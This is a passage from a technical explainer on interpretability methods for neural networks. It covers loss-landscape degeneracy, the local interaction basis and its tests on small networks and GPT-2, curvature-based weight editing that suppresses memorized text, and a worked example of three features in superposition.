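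Suppose one activation, *f*₂, is always twice another, *f*₁, on the training data, so that 2*f*₁ − *f*₂ = 0. Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a neuron's weights from these two activations then leaves its preactivation unchanged. Each neuron in the next layer therefore has one combination of weights that can change without affecting it, so if there are 3,072 neurons, the effective parameter count falls by 3,072.

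Activations rarely have exact dependencies, but near dependencies also count. At tolerance ε, a direction is effectively unused if activations along it are typically smaller than about √ε. A new input could still have a large activation in a direction that the training data never used. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces this risk by pushing the weight combinations that act on unused directions toward zero, since nothing else in the loss constrains them.

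The second source of freedom is dependence among the gradients, or Jacobians. If the output depends only on *p*₁ + *p*₂, adding any amounts to the first neuron's incoming weights and subtracting the same amounts from the second's leaves the output unchanged. Each such dependence frees one combination of weights for every activation in the layer below. Dependence among activations leaves *Wf* unchanged however far the weights move in the free directions, but a zero gradient only guarantees that very small changes have almost no effect. The loss may still rise as the fourth power of a larger change.

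The third source is ReLU neurons that are on for exactly the same training inputs. On every training input, two such neurons either both pass their values through unchanged or both return zero. One can replace the first neuron's value *h*₁ with *h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂ and adjust the outgoing weights to undo the mixing. The new neuron is on for the same inputs as before, because the two preactivations always have the same sign. A group of *s* such neurons has up to *s*² degrees of freedom, compared with *s* if one can only rescale each neuron separately. If all the neurons in a layer switch together, the weights before and after them affect the output only through their product. A linear layer is the special case in which the neurons are always on, and it adds nothing to the effective parameter count. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

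Removing a freedom can also remove connections. In the example with 2*f*₁ = *f*₂, one can add twice each weight from *f*₂ to the matching weight from *f*₁, then set the weights from *f*₂ to zero. The next layer computes the same values, but *f*₂ is no longer connected to it. Bushnaq and colleagues show how to remove at least one connection for each freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronized neurons. This supports their expectation that a less degenerate description is simpler. But the procedure is awkward when the dependencies are only approximate, so they propose the interaction basis for practical use.

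Freedoms can also conflict, as in the cross-shaped example, where using one removes the other. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this favors modular networks. If two parts of a network don't influence each other, a change that is free in one part stays free whatever happens in the other. A connection between the parts reduces the number of compatible freedoms. Under simplifying assumptions, a connection of strength *w* removes a fraction 1 − 2 log *w*/log ε of the freedoms that a connection of strength 1 would remove. With ε = 0.0001, this fraction is one half for *w* = 0.1 and zero for *w* = 0.01.

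They therefore propose finding modules by dividing the network to minimize the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between parts, measured relative to √ε. The argument keeps the weights between the parts fixed, so it doesn't establish that modular networks are more degenerate overall.

### From the Hessian to two small matrices

At the trained weights, the behavioral loss and its first derivatives are zero, so the first derivatives of the outputs determine its curvature. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian's entry for two weights *W*ᵢⱼ and *W*ᵢ′ⱼ′ in the same layer is the average over inputs of

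*f*ⱼ*f*ⱼ′ × Σₖ (∂*y*ₖ/∂*p*ᵢ)(∂*y*ₖ/∂*p*ᵢ′)

Bushnaq and colleagues simplify this with two assumptions. They treat the activations and the gradients as independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. They also treat the layers as separate, which means ignoring every entry of the Hessian that links weights in different layers. Each layer's part of the Hessian then factors into two Gram matrices, which are tables of average products:

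*G*ⱼⱼ′ = average of *f*ⱼ*f*ⱼ′

*K*ᵢᵢ′ = average of Σₖ (∂*y*ₖ/∂*p*ᵢ)(∂*y*ₖ/∂*p*ᵢ′)

Every eigenvalue of the factored Hessian is the product of an eigenvalue of *G* and one of *K*. Suppose three activations feed two neurons through six weights. If *G* has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0, and *K* has 9 and 0, the products are 36, 9 and four zeros, so only two combinations of the six weights affect the loss to second order.

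The factorization also makes the calculation feasible. A matrix from 768 activations to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries, while *G* and *K* together have about 10 million.

*G* describes the activations before the weights act on them, and *K* describes the resulting preactivations. To put both in the same space, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the gradients back through the weights. This gives *M* = *WᵀKW*, the average products of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the activations. They then look for coordinates in which *G* and *M* are both diagonal, so that no two activations are correlated and no two gradients overlap on average.

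### Building the basis

The construction has four steps:

1. Whiten the activations. Rotate them onto the eigenvectors of *G*, drop any direction with an eigenvalue of zero, and divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. *G* is now the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Express *M* in the whitened coordinates and rotate onto its eigenvectors. A rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so *G* remains diagonal.
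3. Drop any direction whose eigenvalue in *M* is zero, because the output doesn't respond to it.
4. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue in *M*, which measures its importance.

If *U* and *D* contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of *G*, and *V* and Λ contain those of *M* in whitened coordinates, the new activations are

*f̂* = Λ^(1/2) *V* *D*^(−1/2) *U* *f*

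*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape* prints the inverse of the first factor in its main text, but its appendix and the companion paper on the local interaction basis use the version above. In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also subtract the average activation first.

If a layer has three uncorrelated coordinates whose gradients don't overlap, *G* and *M* are already diagonal, and each coordinate's importance is the product of its entries in the two matrices.

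| Coordinate | Mean squared activation | Mean squared gradient | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 0 |

PCA would rank the first coordinate highest, then the third, then the second, whereas the interaction basis ranks the second coordinate highest and drops the third. When *G* and *M* are not already diagonal, the importances are the eigenvalues of the product *GM*, and the new directions need not be at right angles in the original space.

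The last step rescales the coordinates so that a small change of a given size has the same average effect on the output along each one. A coordinate's mean square therefore equals its importance.

The local interaction basis replaces the derivatives of the output with derivatives of the next layer's coordinates. The calculation starts at the final layer, where the coordinates come from PCA, and works backward. Because each layer's coordinates are scaled by importance, the calculation for the layer below gives more weight to directions that affect the important ones. The local version takes less computation, and the companion paper reports similar results from both.

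### Invariance, ties and linear networks

Replacing a layer's activations *f* with *Rf*, for any invertible matrix *R*, and its weights *W* with *WR*⁻¹ doesn't change the network's outputs. *G* then becomes *RGRᵀ*. The gradients change in the opposite way, so *M* becomes (*R*⁻¹)ᵀ*MR*⁻¹. In the product of the two, the inner factors cancel:

*GM* becomes *R*(*GM*)*R*⁻¹

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as *GM*, and the interaction basis gives each input the same coordinates as before, except for possible changes of sign.

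In the table's example, dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 lowers its mean square from 100 to 1 and raises its mean squared gradient from 0.01 to 1, so its importance is still 1. But PCA now ranks the unused third coordinate first. The change would also affect a sparse autoencoder, because errors along the first coordinate would contribute 100 times less to its loss. Invariance rules out this dependence on arbitrary scaling, but it doesn't guarantee that the coordinates correspond to features.

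The basis is also not unique if two importances are equal, because any rotation within the plane of those two coordinates works equally well. If the importances are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the coordinates by a large angle.

*G* and *M* contain only average products of pairs, so they don't measure how rarely a feature occurs. If two uncorrelated features are equally important, the method therefore cannot distinguish them from two equal mixtures of them. Sparse coding can often separate such features if they are rarely active together, because the true directions then represent the activations with fewer active latents than the mixtures do.

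In a deep linear network, the interaction basis is given by a singular value decomposition (SVD). If *W′* is the last weight matrix in whitened coordinates, then *M* is *W′ᵀW′*, whose eigenvectors are the input directions in the SVD of *W′*. The outputs' Gram matrix is *W′W′ᵀ*, whose eigenvectors are the output directions. Each input coordinate therefore connects to exactly one output coordinate, and after the final scaling the two have the same value. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so the network has one set of coordinates, the principal components of its output, which pass unchanged from layer to layer. This makes sense because a single matrix can compute anything that successive linear layers can.

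The theory of learning coefficients is also most complete for linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier work had derived the coefficients for deep linear networks, and it derives an upper bound for three-layer networks with a broad class of smooth activation functions.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian differs from input to input. For any single input, the SVD of the Jacobian gives the sparsest possible connections between two layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no proof that their basis gives the sparsest connections over a whole dataset.

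### How well the assumptions hold

Both assumptions about the Hessian come from *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015), which used them to speed up training. Shirodkar points out that *G* and *K* are the two factors in its method, K-FAC. Martens and Grosse approximated the Fisher matrix, which is the Hessian of the behavioral loss when that loss is a KL divergence. They called the independence of activations and gradients "a major approximation" that was unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. The approximation still captured the matrix's coarse structure in a network with four hidden layers of 20 neurons each, trained on small images of digits.

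The evidence for treating layers separately is less relevant to the interaction basis, which depends on the zero directions of the Fisher matrix itself. That evidence concerns the inverse of the matrix, which is needed for training. Most of the large entries in the inverse linked weights in the same layer or in neighboring ones. The Fisher matrix did not have this structure, and a layer-by-layer version approximated it poorly.

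Treating layers separately can miss degeneracy that involves more than one layer. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, where both weights are 1 and the average squared input is 1. All four entries of the Hessian are 1, up to the constant factor, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue reflects the freedom to raise one weight and lower the other by the same factor. Ignoring the entries that link the two layers makes both eigenvalues 1, so this freedom is no longer counted. Freedoms from synchronized neurons also involve two layers, and Shirodkar notes that the interaction basis removes the other two kinds of degeneracy but not the kind these neurons produce.

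In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) applied the approximations one at a time to small networks trained on images of digits and measured how much each one distorted the inverse Hessian. In an eight-layer network, factoring each layer's curvature accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the total error, depending on how long the network had trained. Separating the layers accounted for 7 to 13 percent.

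Between 41 and 60 percent of the total error came from using products of eigenvalues in place of the true curvatures. This kind of error could distort the ranking by importance. Most of the rest came from wrong directions in the factored form, and this mismatch grew with depth. These networks had only 16 neurons per layer and no ReLUs, so the percentages may be quite different in a language model.

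The independence assumption is especially inaccurate for sparse features. Martens and Grosse show that the error depends on statistics that vanish when activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, and sparse features are far from Gaussian. Suppose an activation and the gradient at a neuron in the next layer are each 1 on 10 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise. The factored Hessian gives the weight between them a curvature of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the two always occur together, the true curvature is 0.1. If they never do, it is zero and the weight is free to vary. When each is nonzero on only 1 percent of inputs and they always occur together, the factored Hessian underestimates the curvature by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

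Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong and say that avoiding them might require an overcomplete basis, which could connect their theory to superposition. The case where only one feature is active at a time suggests why. The exact Hessian of a layer is then a sum with one term per feature, and each term pairs the feature's direction in the activations with its own gradient direction. The Hessian of a layer with 768 activations and 2.4 million weights can contain far more than 768 such terms. Averaging the activations and the gradients separately discards the pairing and merges all the activation directions into *G*, which has only 768 eigenvectors.

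A reader of Apollo Research's announcement saw a tension between a theory that favors few effective parameters and a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions. The reader thought both could hold only if the network's relationship to its data was quite special. In the simple case, there seems to be plenty of room for both, because if each of 25,000 features fixed one combination of the 2.4 million weights, about 99 percent of the combinations would still be free.

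Besides preferring the simpler hypothesis, Apollo Research left superposition out because it wanted to make a different bet from other researchers in the field.

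## The local interaction basis and the curvature basis in tests

The local interaction basis (LIB) was an attempt to make a network interpretable using a basis with no more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with PCA on two small networks and two language models. LIB did somewhat better on the small networks but was no easier to interpret on the language models. In 2025, researchers at the company Goodfire used closely related statistics for a coarser purpose, sorting the directions in a language model's weights by curvature, and got much clearer results.

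### From the last layer to the first

LIB works from the final layer back to the first. At the final layer, it only subtracts the average activation and rotates onto the principal components. In each earlier layer, it whitens the activations and then computes, for every input, the Jacobian of the next layer's finished coordinates with respect to the whitened activations. It stacks these Jacobians into one matrix, with a row for each pair of input and next-layer coordinate. The right singular vectors of this matrix are the new directions. LIB drops those with singular values near zero and multiplies each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

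With 1,000 inputs and 60 coordinates in each layer, the table has 60,000 rows and 60 columns. The program doesn't have to store the table, because the 60 × 60 matrix of average products between pairs of columns gives the same directions.

The method assumes that each layer's activations fully determine the next layer's, but in transformers the residual stream bypasses the attention modules and MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore join the residual stream and the module's activations into one vector. They also treat layer normalization separately, because it divides each token's vector by a measure of its spread, so every coordinate affects every other. They store the spread as a separate coordinate that they leave out of the change of basis.

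Attention adds further computation, because a coordinate at one token can affect coordinates at every later token. To avoid computing a derivative for each pair of positions, the researchers multiply the outputs at all positions by random signs, add them up and differentiate the sum once. In the squared derivative, the products between different positions have random signs and cancel on average. One random draw per input was accurate enough. For GPT-2 small, the Jacobian step still took about 24 GPU-hours on 512,000 tokens, while the PCA step used 51 million tokens.

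### Measuring and removing interactions

The new coordinates are meant to interact sparsely, so that each one affects only a few in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the effect of coordinate *j* on coordinate *i* of the next layer with integrated gradients:

*Aᵢⱼ* = *fⱼ* × ∫₀¹ (∂*Fᵢ*/∂*zⱼ* at *z* = α*f*) dα

Here *f* is the layer's activation vector and *F* is the function that computes the next layer from it. The integral averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to *f*.

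Suppose the next coordinate is the product of two coordinates with values 3 and 2. Its derivative with respect to the first coordinate is the value of the second, which rises from 0 to 2 along the line and averages 1, so the first coordinate's contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The first coordinate averages 1.5, so the second's contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The contributions add up to 6, the actual product. Multiplying each coordinate by the product's derivative with respect to it at the endpoint would give 6 for each and a total of 12.

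The strength of a connection is the root mean square of these contributions over the dataset, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. The coordinates and their connections form an interaction graph.

To test how sparse the graph is, the researchers remove connections from weakest to strongest and find how few can remain while the network's performance stays within a set limit. They remove a connection by setting coordinate *j* to zero when computing coordinate *i*, while leaving it unchanged for all other coordinates. The resulting activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces. The test also removes important connections too early if the measured strengths are a poor guide to importance.

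### Two small networks

The first test used one-layer transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve this task by computing cosines of the sum at a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly what to look for. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds, and all reached 100 percent accuracy.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. In the layer between attention and the MLP, the researchers inspected the first 25 coordinates for each seed, or 125 per method, and counted those with incoming connections but no outgoing ones. They found about 14 for PCA and 3 for LIB. PCA also kept many unused directions in the final layer, but there one could run PCA after the next matrix multiplication instead.

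The remaining coordinates were not clearly easier to interpret. Among the ten most important coordinates in each layer, the researchers counted those for which a single frequency explained more than 90 percent of the variance. LIB had 74 over the five seeds and PCA had 68, but without one of the seeds, PCA was slightly ahead, 63 to 61.

The sparsity results were also mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9 percent, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention module in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. The global version of the basis, which uses derivatives of the final layer, performed almost identically in the network where the paper compares the two versions. It needed 131 and 82 connections across the two modules, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version.

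The researchers also ran a clustering algorithm on the interaction graphs to find modules. In one network, after they adjusted a setting, the modules mostly separated the frequencies. The researchers call this example cherry-picked, and the modules in the other networks were less clear.

Results were better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified only 47 to 48 percent of test images correctly, compared with 41 percent for logistic regression on the pixels. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer for every seed. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

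LIB also found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone distinguished them with an AUC of 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946. PCA spread the same information over several directions.

However, the animal or vehicle label explained only 54 percent of the variance along the direction. The rest could have been noise or evidence of a second function. To find out, the researchers replaced each image's coordinate along the direction with the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, whereas erasing an important second function would probably have lowered it. Some gain was to be expected because the replacement gives the network part of the correct answer. Still, the experiment shows that later layers use this direction to tell animals from vehicles, which an AUC alone could not establish.

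### GPT-2 and TinyStories

On language models, most of these advantages disappeared. The first four LIB directions in the middle of GPT-2 small were easy to interpret, but they all represented a token's position. Position explained about 97 percent of their variance. One direction marked the first position, another rose steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves. PCA found much the same directions.

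Directions chosen at random from the rest were mostly hard to interpret. One was most active on the first tokens of surnames and brand names, such as "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also on text that didn't fit this description. Another was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that didn't explain its more moderate activations. The results for PCA were similar, so the Jacobian step didn't make the directions more meaningful.

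In both bases, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of GPT-2's connections while the loss rose by less than 0.1. They consider 0.1 a fairly large increase and chose it only to compare the bases. LIB was slightly sparser than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers. Even removing 95 percent of the possible connections between two sets of 768 coordinates leaves about 29,000, so the graph is still dense.

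On TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model trained on children's stories, LIB was consistently sparser than PCA across attention modules and MLPs. The Jacobian step used about 20 times as many tokens as in the GPT-2 test, so either the smaller model or the extra data could explain the improvement. The researchers didn't repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because even a rise from 80 to 90 percent removable connections would not have made the model understandable.

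Apollo Research called the outcome "mostly a negative result". Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to LIB's assumption. They also had the subjective impression that the latents of sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than LIB directions, but they did not score the two side by side.

The failure is stronger evidence against LIB than against bases in general, because LIB's averages don't account for how rarely features occur. Even dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions did well in the 2023 labeling comparison, so LIB may have failed because it lacks sparse activity, extra directions, or both.

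### Later uses of the Jacobian step

Some later work uses similar calculations to find the part of the activation space that affects the output, without expecting each direction to be a feature. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) takes the SVD of an averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeps between 768 and 1,792 of the 2,304 directions as a "live" space, and projects the activations onto it. Averaging the Jacobian first can discard directions that affect the output. For example, if a direction raises an output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. LIB instead averages the products of Jacobian entries, so the same direction has an average squared effect of 1.

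*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses average products, as LIB does, to rank directions in a 256-dimensional layer of a physics network. It keeps only directions that reappear on separate data, which helps guard against the instability of nearly tied directions.

Some newer evidence also suggests that SVD can find features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) applied it to the weight matrices of single attention heads. The singular vectors lined up with the features in a model where the features were directly observable, and they derived conditions under which this should happen. In real models, they found a predicted sparsity in how heads compute attention, which is indirect evidence of the same alignment.

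This does not contradict the LIB results, because LIB has to fit everything the next layer uses into a single basis, while each attention head has its own singular vectors. The heads together can therefore provide more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each of which reads from at most 64 dimensions, so there can be up to 9,216 input directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

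### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, including Bushnaq, returned to the weights, where the theory behind LIB had started. They used K-FAC, the factored approximation described earlier, to sort the directions in a weight matrix by how much the loss curves along them. They wanted to separate weights that many inputs use from weights that store particular passages of training text.

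Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights can destroy the memory. Averaging over a large dataset reverses the pattern. Suppose the direction that stores a memory has a curvature of 1,000 but matters for only one input in 100,000, while another direction has a curvature of 1 on every input. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1, so the direction that stores the memory is now the flatter one.

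The method uses the same Gram matrices as before, *G* for the activations entering a weight matrix *W* and *K* for the gradients at its output. For eigenvector *uᵢ* of *K* and eigenvector *vⱼ* of *G*, the coefficient

*Cᵢⱼ* = *uᵢᵀWvⱼ*

is the amount that *W* passes from input direction *vⱼ* to output direction *uᵢ*. There are exactly as many pairs as weights, so the pairs form a basis for the weight matrix.

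The edit ranks the pairs by estimated curvature, the product of their eigenvalues, and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total. It sets the coefficients of all other pairs to zero and rebuilds the matrix. If *K* has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and *G* has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. To retain 60 percent, the edit keeps only the first pair. To retain 95 percent, it keeps three pairs, which together include both input directions and both output directions, so the edited matrix can still have full rank.

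Merullo and colleagues estimated the two matrices for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, from about 20 million tokens. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 and retained 60 percent of the curvature. The calculation requires no labels because the gradients come from outputs sampled from the model. However, the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

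### What the edit removed

To measure recitation, the researchers chose training passages that the original model could recite, gave the model 64 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 48. They also tested whether it could produce the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. The table gives percent accuracy on these and several other tests.

| Test | Original model | Edited model |
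|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

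The edit suppressed recitation far more than other abilities, but it did some general damage. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about 0.18 in the loss. Changing the position of the prompts brought back some of the memorized text, raising the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorized text and expect that further training could restore it.

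The losses in mathematics seem to come largely from calculation errors. In one problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Either the model had memorized such sums or it computes them with precise directions that few other inputs use. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The change in factual recall depended on how common the facts were. Accuracy for common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy for the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent of its original value. This fits the averaging argument, since a rarely used fact contributes little to the average curvature.

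The evidence about reasoning is weaker than it looks from the table. The edited model did better at evaluating true-or-false expressions, but in the paper's example of an improvement, the model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true and then reaches the right final answer by misreading the order of operations. Still, scores changed little on most of the tests that involve logic without arithmetic.

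Removing the smallest singular values of selected weight matrices (the SVD edit) is simpler, uses no data or gradients, and gave similar results to the curvature edit. It reduced exact recitation to 3.0 percent for training passages and 17.5 percent for quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in OLMo-2 1B, where the edited model completed 27.7 percent of the quotations, compared with 39.6 percent after the SVD edit. BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove, did much worse on the 7B model, which still recited 60 percent of the quotations.

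Image models allow a cleaner test because researchers can decide what the model has to memorize. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with random labels on 10 percent of its images. The curvature edit reduced the share of these images given their memorized labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent and raised the share given their correct labels from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The SVD edit removed as much memorization but recovered fewer correct labels (58.9 percent) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8 percent.

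### Exact curvature and its limits

Approximation errors in K-FAC could produce some of this separation. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) therefore computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it had learned all 500.

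When the researchers kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, the network classified real images with nearly full accuracy but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cutoff separated them. Curvature can therefore separate memorized from general information in some layers, but in others the two can share the same directions.

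The result also depends on the data used to compute the curvature. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 percent of the real images wrong labels. The separation across the whole network was clear when they computed the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labeled images, but it broke down when they included the mislabeled ones. A language model's training text isn't labeled to show which examples the model memorized, so researchers usually can't remove those examples before computing the curvature.

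Removing flat directions can still improve a network. In small transformers that had memorized a limited set of regression tasks, projecting the weights of one MLP onto its most curved directions improved performance on new tasks, recovering about half of what the network had lost by training for too long. The same edit to an attention module made the network worse.

A linear model shows both why this works and when it fails. Suppose a model has *n* training examples with *r* informative inputs and *d* random inputs, and some of the labels are wrong. The model uses the random inputs to fit the errors in the labels. Removing the weights on those inputs after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

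σ² × *d*/(*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative inputs and 489 random ones, the reduction is 0.98σ².

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions are random, so the edit has to rely on curvature. In the example, each random input has a variance of 1, and an informative input with a variance below about 1.7 can't be cleanly separated from the random ones. Removing flat directions then also removes some useful information. When few labels are wrong, keeping every direction works best. The same problem may affect rare facts in a language model, since they are useful but have little effect on average.

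### Curvature bands and individual features

Two editing methods, *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026), use flat directions in the opposite way. They restrict changes to a model to directions of low curvature, so that new training has little effect on existing abilities. An earlier method, AlphaEdit, restricts changes to directions that a layer's inputs don't use. *CrispEdit* also allows other changes that don't affect the output. In the earlier example with three activations and two neurons, AlphaEdit's rule leaves two of the six combinations of weights free to change, and *CrispEdit*'s leaves four.

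*CurvDelta* reports a better balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities than the methods it compares with. In the OLMo-2 results, however, flat directions also contain arithmetic and rare facts, so this kind of editing may damage abilities that are uncommon in the data used to measure curvature.

None of these methods has to identify what an individual direction represents. Merullo and colleagues compare large bands of directions, such as the top 10 percent and the bottom 50 percent. In one layer, activations from memorized text were about 23 percent stronger along the bottom band than those from ordinary text. Such a band mixes many unrelated memories and skills. A direction's rank indicates how much the model's output depends on it on average, not what the direction represents.

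This also helps explain why curvature could sort OLMo-2's weights when LIB couldn't make GPT-2's activations readable. If many directions have nearly equal curvature, the individual eigenvectors are largely arbitrary, but rotating them among themselves doesn't change the space they span. An edit that removes that whole space therefore doesn't depend on which eigenvectors are chosen, while a description of any single direction in it may be meaningless. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* notes that the edit can be heavy-handed and raises the question of how to make it more precise.

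Mayner makes a more direct comparison in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, another Goodfire report. Mayner started with small networks whose weights researchers had already split into many simple pieces, and tried to group the pieces that belong to the same mechanism. A perfect grouping scored 1 and a random one about 0. Grouping pieces that were active on the same inputs scored 0.99, while K-FAC scored 0.25 and a measure based on the Fisher matrix scored −0.01.

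The comparison may favor joint activity, because the training that produced the pieces also determined when each one should be active. In artificial decompositions where joint activity carried no information, the Fisher measure scored 0.36 and joint activity scored zero. The mechanisms of a language model with 67 million parameters were not known, so Mayner tested how well groups of pieces preserved the model's predictions. Groups based on joint activity again did better than those based on K-FAC.

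## One small representation seen by each method

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell why a method fails there. In a layer with two dimensions and three known features, we can work out by hand what PCA, the interaction basis and a sparse dictionary each find.

Suppose the features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87), *c* = (−0.5, −0.87)

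Each input activates one feature with strength 1, so the activation vector is always *a*, *b* or *c*. The next layer has one ReLU neuron per feature, whose weights are that feature's direction. For the vector *a*, the neurons compute 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. The next layer therefore recovers all three features from the vector's two coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues describe this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. They calculate each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the features with that direction, including its own. Here each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, so the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. In their larger networks, many features clustered at such fractions,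 including 1/2 for opposite pairs and 3/4 for the corners of a tetrahedron.

### Equally common features

If the three features are equally common, the matrix of average products of the activations is

*G* = ⅓(*aaᵀ* + *bbᵀ* + *ccᵀ*)

The covariance matrix has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The activations therefore vary equally in every direction, and PCA cannot single out any pair of axes. A program will still return two perpendicular axes, but sampling noise or rounding errors will determine which ones.

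The interaction basis has no preferred axes either, even though it uses gradients. Only one neuron is on for each input, and the gradient of its output with respect to the activations is its weight vector, which is again *a*, *b* or *c*. The gradient matrix *M* is therefore also half the identity.

*Position* (2025) notes that PCA minimizes the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder. In this layer, any two independent directions reconstruct every vector perfectly, so PCA's axes are only one of infinitely many solutions that minimize this loss.

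A sparse dictionary with the atoms *a*, *b* and *c* describes each vector with one latent of size 1, so the average L1 norm is 1. With horizontal and vertical axes, *b* and *c* each need two coordinates, of sizes 0.5 and 0.87, so the average rises to 1.24. No exact dictionary with unit-length atoms and an offset of zero can get below 1, because latents that total less than 1 can't produce a vector of length 1. The total is exactly 1 only when every active atom points along the vector, so the three feature directions are the only three atoms that reach the minimum.

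This depends on the features occurring separately. If A and B are active together, the vector is *a* + *b* = (0.5, 0.87). The sparsest non-negative code recovers what was present in the input, giving both latents their correct value of 1. An encoder whose rows are the atoms gives each latent only 0.5. This matches what the network computes, because the next layer's neurons have the same weights and also get 0.5.

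The problem is worse if A and B *always* occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Here *a* + *b* = −*c*, so all activations would lie on a single line, and two opposite atoms would describe them perfectly.

### Unequal frequencies

Now suppose A occurs on half of the inputs and B and C on a quarter each. *G* and *M* both become diagonal, with entries of 0.625 and 0.375, so PCA and the interaction basis both choose the horizontal axis first and the vertical axis second. (These figures leave the average activation in. Subtracting it changes the numbers but not the axes.)

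The horizontal coordinate is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The vertical coordinate is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Someone could work out the three features from these two coordinates, but neither coordinate represents only B or only C.

The axes also depend on how common the features are, even when the network's weights stay the same. If B were the most common feature instead of A, the first axis would point along *b*. With frequencies of 40, 35 and 25 percent for A, B and C, the first axis is more than 20 degrees away from each feature's direction.

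A dictionary with its offset fixed at zero has the same three atoms at any of these frequencies, but learning the offset can change them. When A is active on half of the inputs, moving the offset to *a* lowers the average L1 norm from 1 to 0.87. Two atoms are then enough, one pointing from *a* to *b* and the other from *a* to *c*. Feature A has no latent, so the code is empty when A is active. This works because exactly one feature is always present, so the absence of B and C implies A. If at least a fifth of the inputs have no active feature, the best offset is zero again, and A has its own latent.

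### A coordinate that the next layer ignores

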